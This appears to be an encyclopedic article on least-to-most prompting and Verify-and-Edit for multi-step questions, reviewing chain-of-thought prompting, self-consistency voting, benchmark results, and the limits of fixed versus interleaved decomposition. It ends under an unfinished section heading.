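# Least-to-Most Prompting and Verify-and-Edit: Splitting Complex Questions into Sub-Problems and Correcting the Reasoning

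## Background: multi-step questions, prompts and chains of thought

Least-to-most prompting and Verify-and-Edit are two techniques that help a large language model, a program that generates text, answer questions that take several steps. In least-to-most prompting, introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), the model first lists smaller questions that lead to the answer and then solves them in order. Verify-and-Edit (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks the sentences of reasoning the model has already written against facts from a source such as Wikipedia, and rewrites them before the model answers again. Both techniques change only the text given to the model, not the model itself.

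### Prompts and solved examples

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. The user supplies a text called the prompt, and the model continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. If a prompt contains a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the model will probably continue with a French translation of that last sentence.

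Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out the vocabulary for prompts in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A few-shot prompt contains a handful of solved examples for the model to imitate, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Prompting involves no training, so the parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a task, does change them and typically needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

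### Chains of thought

Few-shot prompts did badly on tasks that need reasoning, and larger models often did little better. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought, between the question and the answer in each example. A model given such examples writes out its own steps before answering. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included worked steps it subtracted, added and got 9.

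Zhou and colleagues used a shorter problem as a worked example in one of their prompts, and it shows how the formats differ. Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together?

| Format | The worked answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct | The answer is 12. |
| Chain of thought | Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. Together that makes 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. |
| Sub-questions | We need to know: (1) how many apples Anna has, (2) how many there are in all. (1) 5 + 2 = 7. (2) 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. |

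The arithmetic is the same in the chain of thought and in the sub-question format, but in the sub-question format the model writes a list of sub-questions before it calculates anything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this explicit decomposition in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that use more computation on each question. They describe a chain of thought as implicit decomposition, because its steps reflect the parts of the problem without stating them as questions.

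Wei and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for why writing out the steps helps. To test whether a longer output helps only by giving the model more computation, they had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers. They also tested whether the chain only helps the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case it should help even when it follows the answer, but it did not. Prompting for an equation alone helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on harder word problems. These results suggest that steps in ordinary language help when they come before the answer, which can then build on them.

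The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than when they answered directly. The largest models more than doubled their score on a set of grade-school word problems, but on single-step problems their scores barely changed or fell. Worked examples are optional, since according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought.

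People can also read a written chain and find the mistake. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains that had led Google's LaMDA model to wrong answers. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right and looked repairable, with only a minor error such as a calculation slip or one missing step. The rest contained serious errors of understanding.

### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

A model can pick the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, or sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different chains. Self-consistency, the method introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), samples several chains for one question and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. For sampled answers a₁ to aₘ, it picks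 the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where the term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model writes five chains for the Elsa problem, ending in 12, 7, 12, 8 and 12. The 7 comes from a chain that stops after counting Anna's apples, and the 8 from one that gives Anna 2 fewer apples than Elsa. The other three chains agree on 12, which is the answer.

The vote works because correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter across different ones. The right answer can therefore win even if most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model whose chains succeed only 30% of the time. Out of 40 samples, about 12 would be correct. If the other 28 spread over ten wrong answers, each would get about three votes, and the right answer would win. The argument fails when the mistakes coincide. In the Elsa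 problem, a chain that misreads the question and gives Anna 2 apples in all also ends in 7, so two different errors would lead to the same wrong answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues raise the same objection more generally, noting that a wrong line of reasoning can be popular.

On grade-school word problems, with Google's PaLM model and 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy was nearly the same (74.1%), because the model gave its different chains nearly equal probabilities. Agreement between samples therefore provides information that the probability of a single chain does not. Zhao and colleagues use this agreement by sampling five chains and treating an answer as uncertain, and worth checking, when fewer than three agree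 on it.

### Questions with more than one hop

The Elsa problem contains every fact needed to solve it, but many questions do not, and some do not name the thing one has to look up. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. A question like this, where one fact is needed to look up the next, is called a multi-hop question, and Thom Yorke is its bridge entity.

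In the test sets, the term is a little broader and covers comparisons, such as whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born first. That question also requires two facts, but one can look them up in either order.

### Where chains of thought broke down

One problem with chain-of-thought prompting was that it did worse on questions longer than the examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 on a toy task: joining the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" becomes "ke". The prompt held two examples with full chains of thought, one with two words and one with three. Chain-of-thought prompting got every answer right on lists of those lengths, but only 84.2% on lists of four words and 31.8% on lists of twelve.

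Longer lists offer more chances for error, but accuracy fell more steeply than a constant error rate would produce. If the model had handled each group of four words with the 84.2% accuracy it had on four-word lists, it would have solved about 60% of the twelve-word lists, nearly twice the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured. Using eight examples instead of two helped only a little, raising accuracy on twelve-word lists to 38.4%. The decline was milder on word problems. With a chain of thought for the Elsa problem as the example, the model solved 77% of the problems that take two steps and 39% of those that take five or more. Least-to-most prompting is meant to improve accuracy on questions that are harder than the examples in the prompt.

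The other problem is a false fact within the chain. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961. A chain that begins by identifying this president as John Kennedy will go on to name Kennedy's wife instead of Michelle Obama, even though finding the president and then the spouse is the right approach. Zhao and colleagues found that the reasoning in faulty chains was generally sound even where the facts were wrong.

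The error survives because the model predicts each new word from the text so far, which now includes the sentence about Kennedy. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors in mathematical solutions, and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. Voting does not help if most of the samples contain the same false claim. Verify-and-Edit retrieves outside text to supply the missing information and uses it to rewrite the chain.

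### The test sets

Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on tasks where they could vary the number of steps, or at least count it:

- Last-letter concatenation is the toy task above, with lists of 4 to 12 words.
- SCAN, from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, consists of 20,910 simple commands to translate into actions ("look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK); its length split reserves the commands with the longest action sequences for the test.
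- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- DROP, from Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, has some 96,000 questions that call for counting, adding or sorting things in a Wikipedia paragraph, often a report of an American football game.

Zhao and colleagues needed questions that turn on facts about the world:

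- HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote after reading several Wikipedia passages, most of them multi-hop.
- 2WikiMultihop, which Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, call 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions that they generated from templates, such as who founded the company that distributed the film *La La Land*.
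- FEVER, from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, has 185,445 claims to label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or impossible to decide from it.

Ho and colleagues built their dataset from templates partly because earlier analyses had shown that many HotpotQA questions do not need multi-hop reasoning. A good score on HotpotQA is therefore weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning than the task's name suggests.

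### Reasoning models

Both techniques date from a time when a model wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that learned through this training to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when one was not working. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 12%. Voting among 64 samples raised o1's score to 83%, so self-consistency still helped. GSM8K, by contrast, had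 become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1-Zero model without examples of how to split questions or check reasoning, rewarding it only for correct final answers and the right output format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), later updated to cover this work, the model began to verify its own steps during training, and to stop and reconsider them, without being told to.

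These habits are now widespread. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analysed 192,000 reasoning traces (the written chains) from 18 models. They looked for 28 elements of human reasoning, including verification, backtracking and breaking a whole into its parts, and found nearly all of them. They also compared the traces with those of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning tended to become incoherent when they went wrong, but the models' wrong traces still read as highly coherent, which makes errors harder to spot from the text alone. The models also tended to start building a solution before laying out what the problem involved.

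A method that edits reasoning needs access to the reasoning text. Zhao and colleagues could take a GPT-3 chain of thought apart sentence by sentence. OpenAI chose not to show users o1's raw chain of thought and gave them a model-generated summary instead, so an outside user can do the same only with the text in o1's visible answer.

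## Least-to-most prompting: list the sub-problems, then solve them in order

Chain-of-thought prompting did worse the further a question went beyond the examples in its prompt. In least-to-most prompting, the model solves each sub-problem using the earlier answers, so each solution can stay about as short as the solved examples, however long the question is.

### The two stages

Zhou and colleagues give each stage its own few-shot prompt. The decomposition prompt contains examples of questions broken into sub-problems, followed by the new question, and the model continues it with a list of sub-problems. The solving stage then makes one call, or request to the model, per sub-problem. No information carries over between calls, so the program includes in each solving prompt some solved examples, then the sub-problems answered so far with their answers, and then the next sub-problem.

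```
least_to_most(facts, question):
    # Stage 1: decomposition
    subproblems = model(decomposition_examples + facts + question)

    # Stage 2: solving
    transcript = solving_examples + facts
    for each s in subproblems, then question:
        answer = model(transcript + s)
        transcript = transcript + s + answer

    return answer
```

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about a water slide. Amy takes 4 minutes to climb to the top and 1 minute to slide down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. How many times can she slide before it closes? The decomposition call returns one sub-question, how long each trip takes. The next call contains the story and that sub-question, and the model adds 4 and 1 to get 5 minutes. The last call contains the story, the sub-question, its answer of 5 minutes and the original question. The model divides 15 by 5 and answers 3.

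The model writes the whole list of sub-problems before it solves any of them, and the program never changes the list afterward, so the decomposition is fixed.

The name comes from educational psychology, where least-to-most prompting means helping a student learn a new skill through a progressive series of prompts. The language-model version is only loosely similar, because its questions get harder, whereas a teacher usually starts with the smallest hint and gives more help if the student is stuck.

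Solving sub-problems in separate calls uses more computation than a single chain of thought. A question with n sub-problems, counting the original question as the last, needs n + 1 calls, one to list the sub-problems and one to solve each. In each solving call, the model rereads all the earlier questions and answers. That adds up to n(n − 1)/2 question-answer pairs, or 55 for a question with 11 sub-problems.

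For some tasks, one prompt can cover both stages. Zhou and colleagues did this for the GSM8K word problems, where the model lists numbered sub-questions and answers them in the same text, using the sub-question format from the Elsa problem. A short follow-up call, ending in "The answer is:", then extracts the final number. The GSM8K results therefore measure the effect of listing the sub-questions first, but not of solving each one in its own call.

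### One list, call by call

The role of the examples is clearest in last-letter concatenation, where the solving prompt has two. In the first, the last letters of "think" and "machine", k and e, are joined into "ke". The second, for "think, machine, learning", starts from the result that "think, machine" outputs "ke", then adds the g from "learning" to make "keg".

The short list is a base case, small enough to solve directly. The longer one shows a recursive step, a rule for getting from the answer for one list to the answer for a list with one more word. By repeating that step, the model can in principle handle a list of any length. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same two lists and differed only in working out "keg" from the beginning, so its examples didn't show how to reuse an earlier answer.

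The decomposition prompt shows how to break a list into sublists that grow by one word at a time. The model made no mistakes in this stage, even on long lists. For "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", the calls are as follows, starting with the two-word sublist, which is the base case.

| Call | List at the end of the prompt | What the model has to write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (decomposition) | gratified, contract, fortitude, blew | The sublists, from the shortest to the complete list | Three lists to solve |
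| 2 | gratified, contract | The last letters are "d" and "t" | dt |
| 3 | gratified, contract, fortitude | The shorter list outputs "dt", and the last letter of "fortitude" is "e" | dte |
| 4 | gratified, contract, fortitude, blew | The shorter list outputs "dte", and the last letter of "blew" is "w" | dtew |

By call 4, the prompt contains both shorter lists with their answers, and the model only has to add one letter to three others. It failed to join "dte" and "w", dropping the "w" and giving "dte" as its final answer.

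### Results on longer lists

Unless another model is named, the results below come from code-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model used in the earlier list experiment. They are mainly of historical interest, because splitting a question often does little for the models of 2025 and 2026. For each list length, Zhou and colleagues built 500 test lists from random Wiktionary words, and they gave each method two solved examples. The table shows the percentage of lists each method got right.

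| Words in the list | Examples with answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Even with more examples, chain of thought reached only about half the accuracy of least-to-most prompting on lists of twelve words.

Least-to-most prompting also becomes less accurate as lists get longer, but most of the drop is what one would expect from having more steps. If the chance of error were the same for every word in a list, chain of thought's scores would correspond to error rates of 4.2% per word on four-word lists and 9.1% on twelve-word lists. The rates for least-to-most prompting would be 1.5% and 2.5%, so its error rate starts lower and rises less as lists grow.

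Zhou and colleagues found that very few of the remaining errors came from picking the wrong last letter. Most were mistakes in joining two strings, usually a dropped or added letter. For "hollow, supplies, function, gorgeous", the model had to join "wsn" and "s" but wrote "wsnss" instead of "wsns". This is probably because the model processes text as tokens rather than letters, so copying a meaningless string and adding a letter is harder for it than it looks.

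Breaking the problem up makes each step small, but these errors carry forward because the program pastes each answer into the next prompt without checking it. If the model drops a letter at the fifth word of a twelve-word list, every later call starts from the wrong string.

### Commands in the SCAN language

SCAN poses a similar challenge with commands instead of lists. Its language has only 13 words: four movements (walk, look, run, jump), "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". For the length split, Lake and Baroni put the 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions into the training set and the 3,920 that take 24 to 48 actions into the test set. Every part of a test command also occurs in training, but in shorter combinations.

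Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older type of neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. The best of them solved 20.8% of the test commands. When they told that network the required length of each output, its score rose to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only part of the problem. Even with this help, accuracy fell from 96% on commands that required 24 actions to 23% on commands that required 48.

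Least-to-most prompting used 8 examples of how to decompose a command and 14 examples of how to translate one into actions. The translation examples used Python notation as shorthand, in which `"LOOK" * 2` stands for two looks, and a script expanded the result into the full sequence of actions.

One of Lake and Baroni's test commands is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice". "Around left" means turning left and doing the movement four times, until the walker has made a full circle, while "opposite right" means turning right twice before moving. If the model follows the pattern of the decomposition examples, it works through these commands in turn:

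| Command | Translation |
|---|---|
| jump left | `"TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP"` |
| jump around left | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4` |
| jump around left twice | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 2` |
| walk opposite right | `"TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK"` |
| walk opposite right thrice | `("TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK") * 3` |
| The whole command | The third and fifth translations, joined with a plus sign |

The expanded answer has 16 + 9 = 25 actions. Each row needs only one new operation on a result already in the prompt. The shorthand also removes some of the difficulty that Lake and Baroni's networks faced, because the model doesn't have to keep count while writing out 48 actions.

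Least-to-most prompting translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly. Chain-of-thought prompting, with the same 14 translation examples but no decomposition, reached 16.2%, and examples without reasoning steps reached 16.7%. Least-to-most prompting also helped two other OpenAI models, though less. An earlier code model, code-davinci-001, reached 60.7%, and text-davinci-002 reached 76.0% on a random sample of 100 commands. Neither model translated any commands correctly with chain-of-thought prompting.

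At 99.7% accuracy, the model failed on 13 of 3,920 commands, and the failures fall into two groups. In six, the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around". For the command "walk opposite right twice after run around right thrice", it correctly translated "run around right" as a turn and a run, repeated 4 times. Doing that three times should give 12 repetitions, but the model wrote 9.

In the other seven failures, the model treated "after" as if it were "and". "After" reverses the order of the two halves, so "run opposite left thrice after run around left twice" begins with running around left. The model translated both halves correctly but joined them in the order they appear in the command.

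### How much the examples supplied

SCAN was built to test whether a learner can work out the rules of a small language from examples and then apply them to longer commands. The least-to-most prompt largely hands over the rules. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translation examples so that they would cover the meaning of every command, and one can check this against the grammar, which *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reprints. Grouped by the part of the grammar they explain, the examples are:

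| Part of the grammar | Translation examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Turning | turn left; turn right |
| A movement with a direction | jump left; run right |
| Repetition | look twice; run and look twice; jump right thrice |
| "Opposite" | turn opposite left; turn opposite right; walk opposite left |
| "Around" | turn around left; turn around right; walk around left |
| Joining two commands | walk after run; "run and look twice" from above also shows "and" |

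All 13 words and every kind of rule appear. The grammar has no recursion, so commands cannot nest to arbitrary depth, and the longest has nine words. Someone who knows the grammar can therefore write a procedure that works for every command in the test.

Six of the 13 failures occurred when "twice" or "thrice" applied to a phrase with "around", a combination that none of the 14 examples shows. The other seven involved "after", which appears in only one example. With so few cases this could be coincidence, but it suggests that the model was most reliable on the exact combinations shown in the prompt.

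Zhou and colleagues contrast their result with specialised systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules and train on the whole SCAN training set of more than 15,000 examples, whereas their own method needed "just 14". That number leaves out the eight decomposition examples. The examples also differ in kind, because a training example only pairs a command with its actions and the system has to work out why they match, while each example in the prompt explains the translation step by step and was written by someone who already knew the rules. The 99.7% is good evidence that the model could follow a set of written rules in the right order on problems longer than any it had been shown, but little evidence of whether it could have found the rules itself.

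Even so, the rules were not enough without the decomposition. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 explanations and failed on five out of six commands. The difference must come from the eight decomposition examples and the separate calls they made possible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of each.

A language is harder to handle when its vocabulary is too large for a handful of examples to cover. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) took up this problem in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, a follow-up from an overlapping Google team. They call SCAN artificial and turn to more realistic semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can process. One of their test sets was CFQ, which involves translating questions into database queries.

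Least-to-most prompting needed two changes to work on CFQ, a more realistic task. First, the model breaks the sentence down by its grammatical structure instead of imitating a few sample decompositions. Second, the program uses this breakdown to select suitable solved examples for each question. The model then builds the query piece by piece. This approach set a new record on CFQ with 1% of the training data that traditional methods use. Solving the parts in order still worked, but a short fixed prompt could no longer explain the whole language.

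### Reading passages and word problems

The last-letter and SCAN tasks both follow strict rules. Zhou and colleagues also tested questions in ordinary English, where no rule determines how to split a question. They reported DROP results separately for the 1,862 questions about American football and the other 3,988. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No examples | Examples with answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
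|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, other passages | 43.86 | 58.78 | 74.77 | 82.45 |
| DROP, football | 51.77 | 62.73 | 59.56 | 73.42 |
| GSM8K | 16.38 | 17.06 | 60.87 | 62.39 |

On DROP, least-to-most prompting beat chain of thought by 7.7 points on the general passages and by 13.9 points on football. Chain of thought scored lower on football than prompting with examples that gave only the answers, so writing out steps does not always help.

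Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to most DROP questions being trivial to decompose. To work out how many yards longer the longest field goal was than the shortest, for instance, the model has to find two numbers in the passage and subtract. It needs no outside knowledge, and the sub-questions follow almost directly from the question's wording.

The GSM8K word problems gave a much smaller gain of 1.5 points, or about 20 problems in a test set of 1,319. Breaking the result down by the number of steps in the expected solution shows where it came from:

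| Steps in the solution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.68 | 67.29 | 59.39 | 39.07 |
| Least-to-most | 74.53 | 68.91 | 59.73 | 45.23 |

Least-to-most prompting was 2 points worse on the shortest problems, about the same on three- and four-step problems, and 6 points better on the longest. This fits the method's purpose, because the solved example in both prompts, the Elsa problem, takes only two steps. A model that can solve a problem by imitating the example gains nothing from listing sub-questions first, and it may make a mistake in the list.

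Least-to-most prompting's advantage on GSM8K also depended on the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues engineered the prompts more carefully, chain of thought matched or slightly beat it, with 68.61% against 68.01% in one comparison. Better prompts had raised chain of thought's accuracy by almost 8 points, about five times the original gap between the two methods. For these word problems, the choice of solved examples mattered more than whether the model listed sub-questions.

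The model's main weakness was listing the sub-problems. Zhou and colleagues found that it could solve almost all GSM8K problems when they gave it a correct list.

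## Where a decomposition fixed in advance fails

Least-to-most prompting fixes the list of sub-problems before solving any of them, so a bad list is not corrected along the way. In an interleaved decomposition, the model solves each sub-problem before writing the next, so each answer can affect later sub-problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, but call the fixed kind decomposition-first.

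Researchers use these labels inconsistently. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) lists least-to-most prompting among the interleaved methods, probably because the model solves the sub-problems one by one. *ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) counts it as fixed. A simple test is whether the answer to one sub-problem can change which sub-problem comes next. In least-to-most prompting it cannot, so by this test the decomposition is fixed.

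### A wrong list that nothing repairs

Zhou and colleagues give an example from the DROP reading questions. In the passage, French galleys under Polin accompany the fleet of the Ottoman admiral Barbarossa in 1544, and Barbarossa lays waste to Porto Ercole, Giglio, Talamona and Lipari. The question is how many cities Polin laid waste to on his way to Constantinople. The decomposition call returned only the original question with its two halves swapped, so the model had to answer in one step, as it would have without decomposition. A useful first sub-question would have been which cities the passage names. One of the football examples in the prompts starts this way. Its first sub-question for counting the scoreless quarters in a game is which quarters were scoreless.

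Zhou and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen failures on DROP. They traced 13 to a wrong answer to a sub-problem and four to the list of sub-problems. In the other three, the answer key was wrong.

The list mattered more on the GSM8K word problems, where the model could solve almost every problem once it had a correct list. Zhou and colleagues wrote those lists by hand and did not find the result surprising, because someone who can break a problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it. The handwritten lists also limit what the experiment shows, because they already gave the operations and their order and left the model little more than the arithmetic.

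A later experiment suggests the opposite. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on competition mathematics, with one model writing the plan and another carrying it out. A larger solving model raised accuracy much more than a larger planning model did. Which stage is weaker seems to depend on the problems and the models.

Huang and colleagues note that when a method sets its sub-tasks at the start, one error leads to failure unless the method has some way to adjust. Least-to-most prompting guards against this only weakly, by always asking the original question last. If the list contains an irrelevant sub-problem, the model makes an unnecessary call but can still answer correctly. If a necessary one is missing, the last step may be too big. Yang and colleagues warn that models make both mistakes when they write their own lists.

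*PreFlect* (2026) tested how much it helps an agent to revise its plan as it works, using GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that often require web searches and other tools. An agent running on GPT-4.1 solved 51.5% of the tasks with a fixed plan and 58.2% when it could revise the plan along the way. Most of the gain came from the easiest tasks, where its success rate rose from 54.7% to 71.7%.

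### A next question that depends on an unknown answer

A fixed list can handle answers that are not yet known, because a later sub-question can refer to an earlier answer with a placeholder. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, split the question "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" like this:

1. What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use?
2. What type of material is #1 made out of?
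3. What is the melting point of #2?
4. Can a microwave's temperature reach at least #3?

Whatever the battery turns out to be, the next question is still what it is made of. A fixed list fails when the answer determines which question to ask next. Suppose an airline cancels Mia's flight from Oslo to Bergen, and she wants to know when she can get to the centre of Bergen. The right sub-questions depend on whether another flight has a free seat:

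| Step | If a later flight has a seat | If no flight has a seat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a later flight today have a free seat? | Does a later flight today have a free seat? |
| 2 | When does that flight land? | When does the next train leave? |
| 3 | How long is the trip from the airport to the centre? | How long does the train take? |
| 4 | When can Mia reach the centre? | When can Mia reach the centre? |

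A model that writes the list in advance has to guess which column it will need. If it chooses the flight questions and every flight is full, step 2 is about a flight that does not exist, and the model may invent a landing time. If it chooses the train questions and a flight does have a seat, it may answer each one correctly and still give an arrival time hours too late. A list with both sets would cover both cases, but some of its questions would always be useless. The problem grows quickly with more forks, since three yes-or-no forks, each leading to different questions, can produce eight paths.

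Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, describe the same limit in their method, in which a model writes a complete plan of tool calls, with placeholders, before any of them runs. One task in a simulated household is to put a vase in a safe. The room has 26 other places to look, including shelves, drawers and cabinets. Because the plan is written before the vase has been found, it has to cover all of them. An agent that looks as it goes would check 13.5 places on average, if there is one vase and it is equally likely to be in any of the 26.

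The plan can also fail when a search does not return what the model expected. Xu and colleagues describe plans that look a person up on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age from the result. If the text does not give the age, the plan has no other way to find it. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) argue more generally in *DecomposeR* that a plan written before any search is based only on the model's guess about what is worth looking for. Their planner therefore revises its plan once after seeing the search results.

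Ahmadnia and Caragea compared the two kinds of decomposition. In one version of their method, the model wrote all the questions first and then answered them in order. In the other, it wrote each question after seeing the earlier answers. They tested seven models on three tasks: murder mysteries, multi-hop questions, and joining the second-to-last letters of four words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models and three styles of prompt.

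| Task | Fixed list | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| Multi-hop questions | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Second-to-last letters | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| All three | 61.1 | 62.2 |

Models gained about one point on average from choosing their questions one at a time, but Llama 3.1 8B gained six points and Phi-4 lost two.

This is weak evidence that branching matters. The two versions scored the same on the murder mysteries, where one would most expect an answer to change the next question. Most of the gain came from the letter task, where the steps are known from the start. The comparison also favoured the interleaved version. Both versions voted over the answers they reached after each question, but the interleaved version always asked the maximum of ten questions, while the fixed version stopped when its list ran out and so often had fewer votes. The tasks supplied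 all the text the model needed, so it never had to deal with a failed search.

### A part that cannot be solved on its own

In the SCAN command language, "walk twice" always means two walks, whatever the rest of the command is. The questions in CFQ, which a model has to translate into database queries, are less convenient. Drozdov and colleagues give two that contain the phrase "a art director" (the dataset's grammar is imperfect), where M0, M1 and so on stand for names:

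| Question | Translation of "a art director" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Did M1 star … a art director and editor of M0 | `?x0 art_directed M0` | Someone was art director of M0 |
| What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed | `?x1 a art_director` | Someone is an art director |

If the sub-problem were just "a art director", the model could not know which translation to use. The version of least-to-most prompting that Drozdov and colleagues developed for such questions, called dynamic least-to-most prompting, works in three steps:

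1. **Parse the sentence.** Through a series of prompts, the model identifies the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases, which gives a tree showing how they fit together.
2. **Choose matching examples.** The program compares this tree with those of 1,000 translated sentences from the training data. It looks for sentences with a similar overall structure, and then for sentences that contain the same small phrases. Each question gets between 4 and 35 examples.
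3. **Solve in order.** The program turns the tree into a series of increasingly complex sentences. The model translates them one by one, with the earlier translations in the prompt.

One question asks which works had M3 as their director and, as their producer, an art director employed by both M1 and M2. Its sub-problems are:

- What was directed by M3
- What was produced by an art director
- What was produced by an art director that M1 employed
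- What was produced by an art director that M1 and M2 employed
- The whole question

Each sub-problem is a complete question, so "art director" always comes with the words that settle its meaning.

This method answered 95.0% of the CFQ test questions correctly, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which trained on the full set of about 96,000 examples. On COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, it scored 99.2% while choosing from a pool of only 89 examples, close to the 99.5% of the best trained system in the comparison. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, it scored 94.4%, against 87.2% for chain-of-thought prompting, even though the latter took a vote over 16 sampled answers.

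Dynamic least-to-most prompting selects its examples dynamically, but its decomposition is fixed. The program has the whole list of sub-problems before the model translates the first one, and no translation changes the list. This is enough for CFQ because the question's wording already shows its structure.

### A prompt written for another kind of problem

A decomposition prompt that works for one kind of problem may fail for another. Zhou and colleagues found that examples of splitting math word problems do not teach a model to split common-sense questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so those questions need a new prompt.

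That question comes from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that Geva and colleagues designed so that the reasoning steps do not appear in the wording. As a rule of thumb, they call a question explicit if its decomposition can be written using only words from the question, their inflected forms and function words such as "the" or "of". The Elsa problem is explicit because the sub-question "How many apples does Anna have?" reuses its words.

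Splitting the Aristotle question in the same literal way gives two sub-questions: what items did Aristotle use, and was a laptop one of them? No source lists everything Aristotle used, so the first can't be looked up. Better sub-questions would be when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented, and whether laptops existed in his lifetime. To write them, the model has to think of comparing dates, which is not in the question.

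Some of the crowd workers who wrote decompositions for StrategyQA made the same mistake of splitting questions literally. To prevent this, Geva and colleagues showed the workers relevant facts and asked them to name a Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer to each step.

Even a prompt rewritten for the new task may fail. Ahmadnia and Caragea adapted the least-to-most prompt from last letters to second-to-last letters, following the same template. On four-word lists, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 12.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 92.8% to 6.4% for Phi-4. The likely reason is that the template splits the list into words but has no sub-problem for finding the right letter inside each word, which is now the hard part.

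Newer prompts often omit solved examples. *D²Plan* (2026) prompts the model for two to five numbered sub-questions and shows it only the format of the answer. ReHoPER uses the same general instructions for every task. This removes the need to write new examples for each kind of problem, but the model still has to work out how to split each problem correctly.

### The case for a fixed list

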